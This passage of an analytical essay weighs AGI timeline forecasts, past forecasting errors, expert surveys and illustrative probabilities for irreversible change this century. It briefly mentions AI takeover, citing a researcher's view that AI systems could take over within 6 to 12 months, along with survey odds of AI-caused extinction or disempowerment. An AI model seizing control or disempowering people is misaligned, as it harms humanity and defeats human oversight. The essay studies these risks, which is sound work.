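Three months later, the group changed its forecasts because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that the first milestone in the table, a superhuman AI researcher, would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect one in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely on METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

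thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, again assuming that nobody slows progress. This condition matters, because AI companies have already paused some of their work and could do so again.

### How good have past forecasts been?

In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did.

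In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). On this curve, population doubles each time the time left until that date halves. Starting from about 3 billion people in 1960, it gives about 5.5 billion for 1990, close to the true figure of 5.3 billion. It gives 20 billion for late 2016, but the true figure was about 7.5 billion because people had begun to have fewer children. A growth curve can therefore fit the data for decades after its publication and then fail badly.

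Forecasters have recently often underestimated how soon AI would achieve specific results. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In spring 2026, the institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be about three and a half hours, meaning that the leading AI system would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert that long. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

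The AI Impacts surveys suggest a similar bias. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If respondents were using all the available evidence, their dates should move later about as often as earlier. The latest answers also predate nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

*AI 2027* erred slightly in the other direction. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the *AI 2027* group estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and moved their likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By August, using different measures, they put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. They had also expected China's government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. The group's forecasts moved later and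 then earlier again within a year, so the latest date could easily move too.

Forecasts can underestimate progress on one kind of work and overestimate it on another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* admits to greatly underestimating progress on software tasks that are easy to check. Time horizons on these tasks were expected to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tests, but they turned out to be about 20 times longer. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. The failed forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence that the surveys underestimate progress on well-defined problems, but weaker evidence about AGI, which must also handle less well-defined work.

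Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, so its prediction can be tested soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to check and argues that it is unlikely to come true.

### Why a date for AGI is not a date for irreversible change

After the first AGI is built, companies would still have to build enough computers to run it widely, and organisations would have to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

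In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within 30 years of machines being able to outperform people at every task. If machines reached that level in 2042, this would mean an 80% chance of the speedup by 2072. The median respondent also gave "about even" odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

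Economic forecasts are more modest. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that in the fastest scenarios experts considered, American growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War.

AI could also transform society without meeting a strict definition of AGI. On average, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans, but their median forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because extreme answers affect averages more than medians.

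The delay after AGI also depends on the change. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to surround the sun with mirrors takes 31 years, so construction would have to start by 2069 to finish this century. That would leave 19 years to develop the self-copying machines if AGI arrived in 2050, but only four if it arrived in 2065. Other changes might need no delay, or happen before AGI. People could release an engineered pathogen without AGI, and a political group could secure its hold on power long before it was able to make that hold permanent. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

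### A chain of probabilities

The table below uses illustrative probabilities to show how uncertainty about each premise affects the conclusion. **These numbers are not a forecast.** A change is "far-reaching" if it predictably affects the value of the long-term future. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Low | Middle | High | Overall chance if only this premise varies |
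|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists by 2065 | 60% | 75% | 90% | 7–11% |
| Technology in general then speeds up about tenfold | 20% | 50% | 80% | 4–15% |
| A far-reaching irreversible change becomes feasible this century | 50% | 70% | 90% | 7–12% |
| Someone makes or causes such a change by 2100 | 10% | 35% | 60% | 3–16% |

The overall chance is about 9% with all the middle values, 0.6% with all the low ones, and 39% with all the high ones. In this example, the result depends least on the date of AGI, which is the subject of most surveys. It depends most on whether anyone would make or cause the change. No survey here covers that directly, and it depends on politics as much as on technology.

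The ranking of which premises matter most depends on the range chosen for each one. The low value for AGI matches the estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but the other values are only illustrative. For a reader who thought AGI had a 5% chance of existing by 2065, the AGI premise would matter most.

Multiplying separate estimates can also give the wrong answer, because the premises share causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and that three premises are each 90% likely if it can and 10% likely if it can't. Each premise is then 50% likely overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is 36.5%, because they tend to be true together.

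The timing of AGI also connects the premises. If an irreversible change had a 1% chance of happening in each year after AGI, the chance of it happening by 2100 would be 48% if AGI arrived in 2035 and 30% if it arrived in 2065. Earlier AGI would also leave less time to prepare safeguards, which could raise the yearly risk. But rapid progress at one step could also make the next less likely, for example if a frightening AI incident persuaded governments to restrict the technology.

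### MacAskill's estimate of a third

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance is a standard measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so this is an estimate of how much this century might settle about the future.

This is different from a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, with equal probability. The expected variance would fall by a third if events this century had a one-in-three chance of settling which it will be and otherwise changed nothing. It would fall by the same amount if events were certain to shift the probability to about 79% for one outcome or the other, without settling the outcome.

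The estimate also covers good outcomes, and MacAskill expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

The figure is his overall judgement, not a calculation. He thinks that AGI will probably arrive this century, that explosive technological and industrial growth would more likely than not follow, and that powerful people would then try to keep their position, as they often have before. For the arrival of AGI, he cites a 2025 Metaculus forecast that gave a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. There is much less evidence for the later steps, so the figure is best taken as one informed person's opinion. A sceptic who accepted the same AGI forecasts could reasonably choose a much lower one.

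Some estimates cover only the risk of disaster. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

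IDM also describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition of catastrophe included losses of over $100 billion. Societies recover from losses of that size, so these probabilities are weak evidence about irreversible change.

### What ordinary progress would bring by 2100

At the baseline rate of 1.25% a year, technology as measured by productivity would improve about 2.5-fold between 2026 and 2100. A technology explosion would fit 100 years of progress at that rate into a decade, which is more than the 74 years' worth expected by 2100. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the equation behind the baseline would give about a 1.6-fold improvement by 2100, equal to 39 years of progress at the baseline rate.

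Suppose instead that a century of progress happened during the 2040s and the usual rate then resumed. By 2100, the world would have had 164 years of progress, giving it technology that it would otherwise reach around 2190. Among changes that depend on technology alone, the speedup matters most for those that require inventions from those extra 90 years.

Several irreversible changes probably don't require a rapid speedup in technological progress, including those caused by mirror bacteria, gene drives and engineered pathogens. Human research could also produce AGI, and AI systems could then enforce a government's rule even if science and industry advanced at their usual pace. If prices fall at historical rates, continuous AI surveillance of every person would cost 1% of the world's 2022 output some time between 2033 and 2058.

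Changes that require a huge physical scale depend almost entirely on an industrial explosion. Even if energy use grew by 3% a year, it would rise only about ninefold by 2100, to less than 0.1% of the sunlight reaching Earth. That is far too little to warm the planet by tens of degrees through waste heat or to support mass launches to other galaxies.

How much the speedup matters to the overall conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous AGI would be without one. With the middle values in the table, a world with AGI and a speedup has about a 25% chance of a far-reaching irreversible change. If a world with AGI but no speedup had a 10% chance, the possibility of a speedup would account for about two-fifths of the total risk from AGI. If that chance were only 2%, the possibility of a speedup would account for about 85%.
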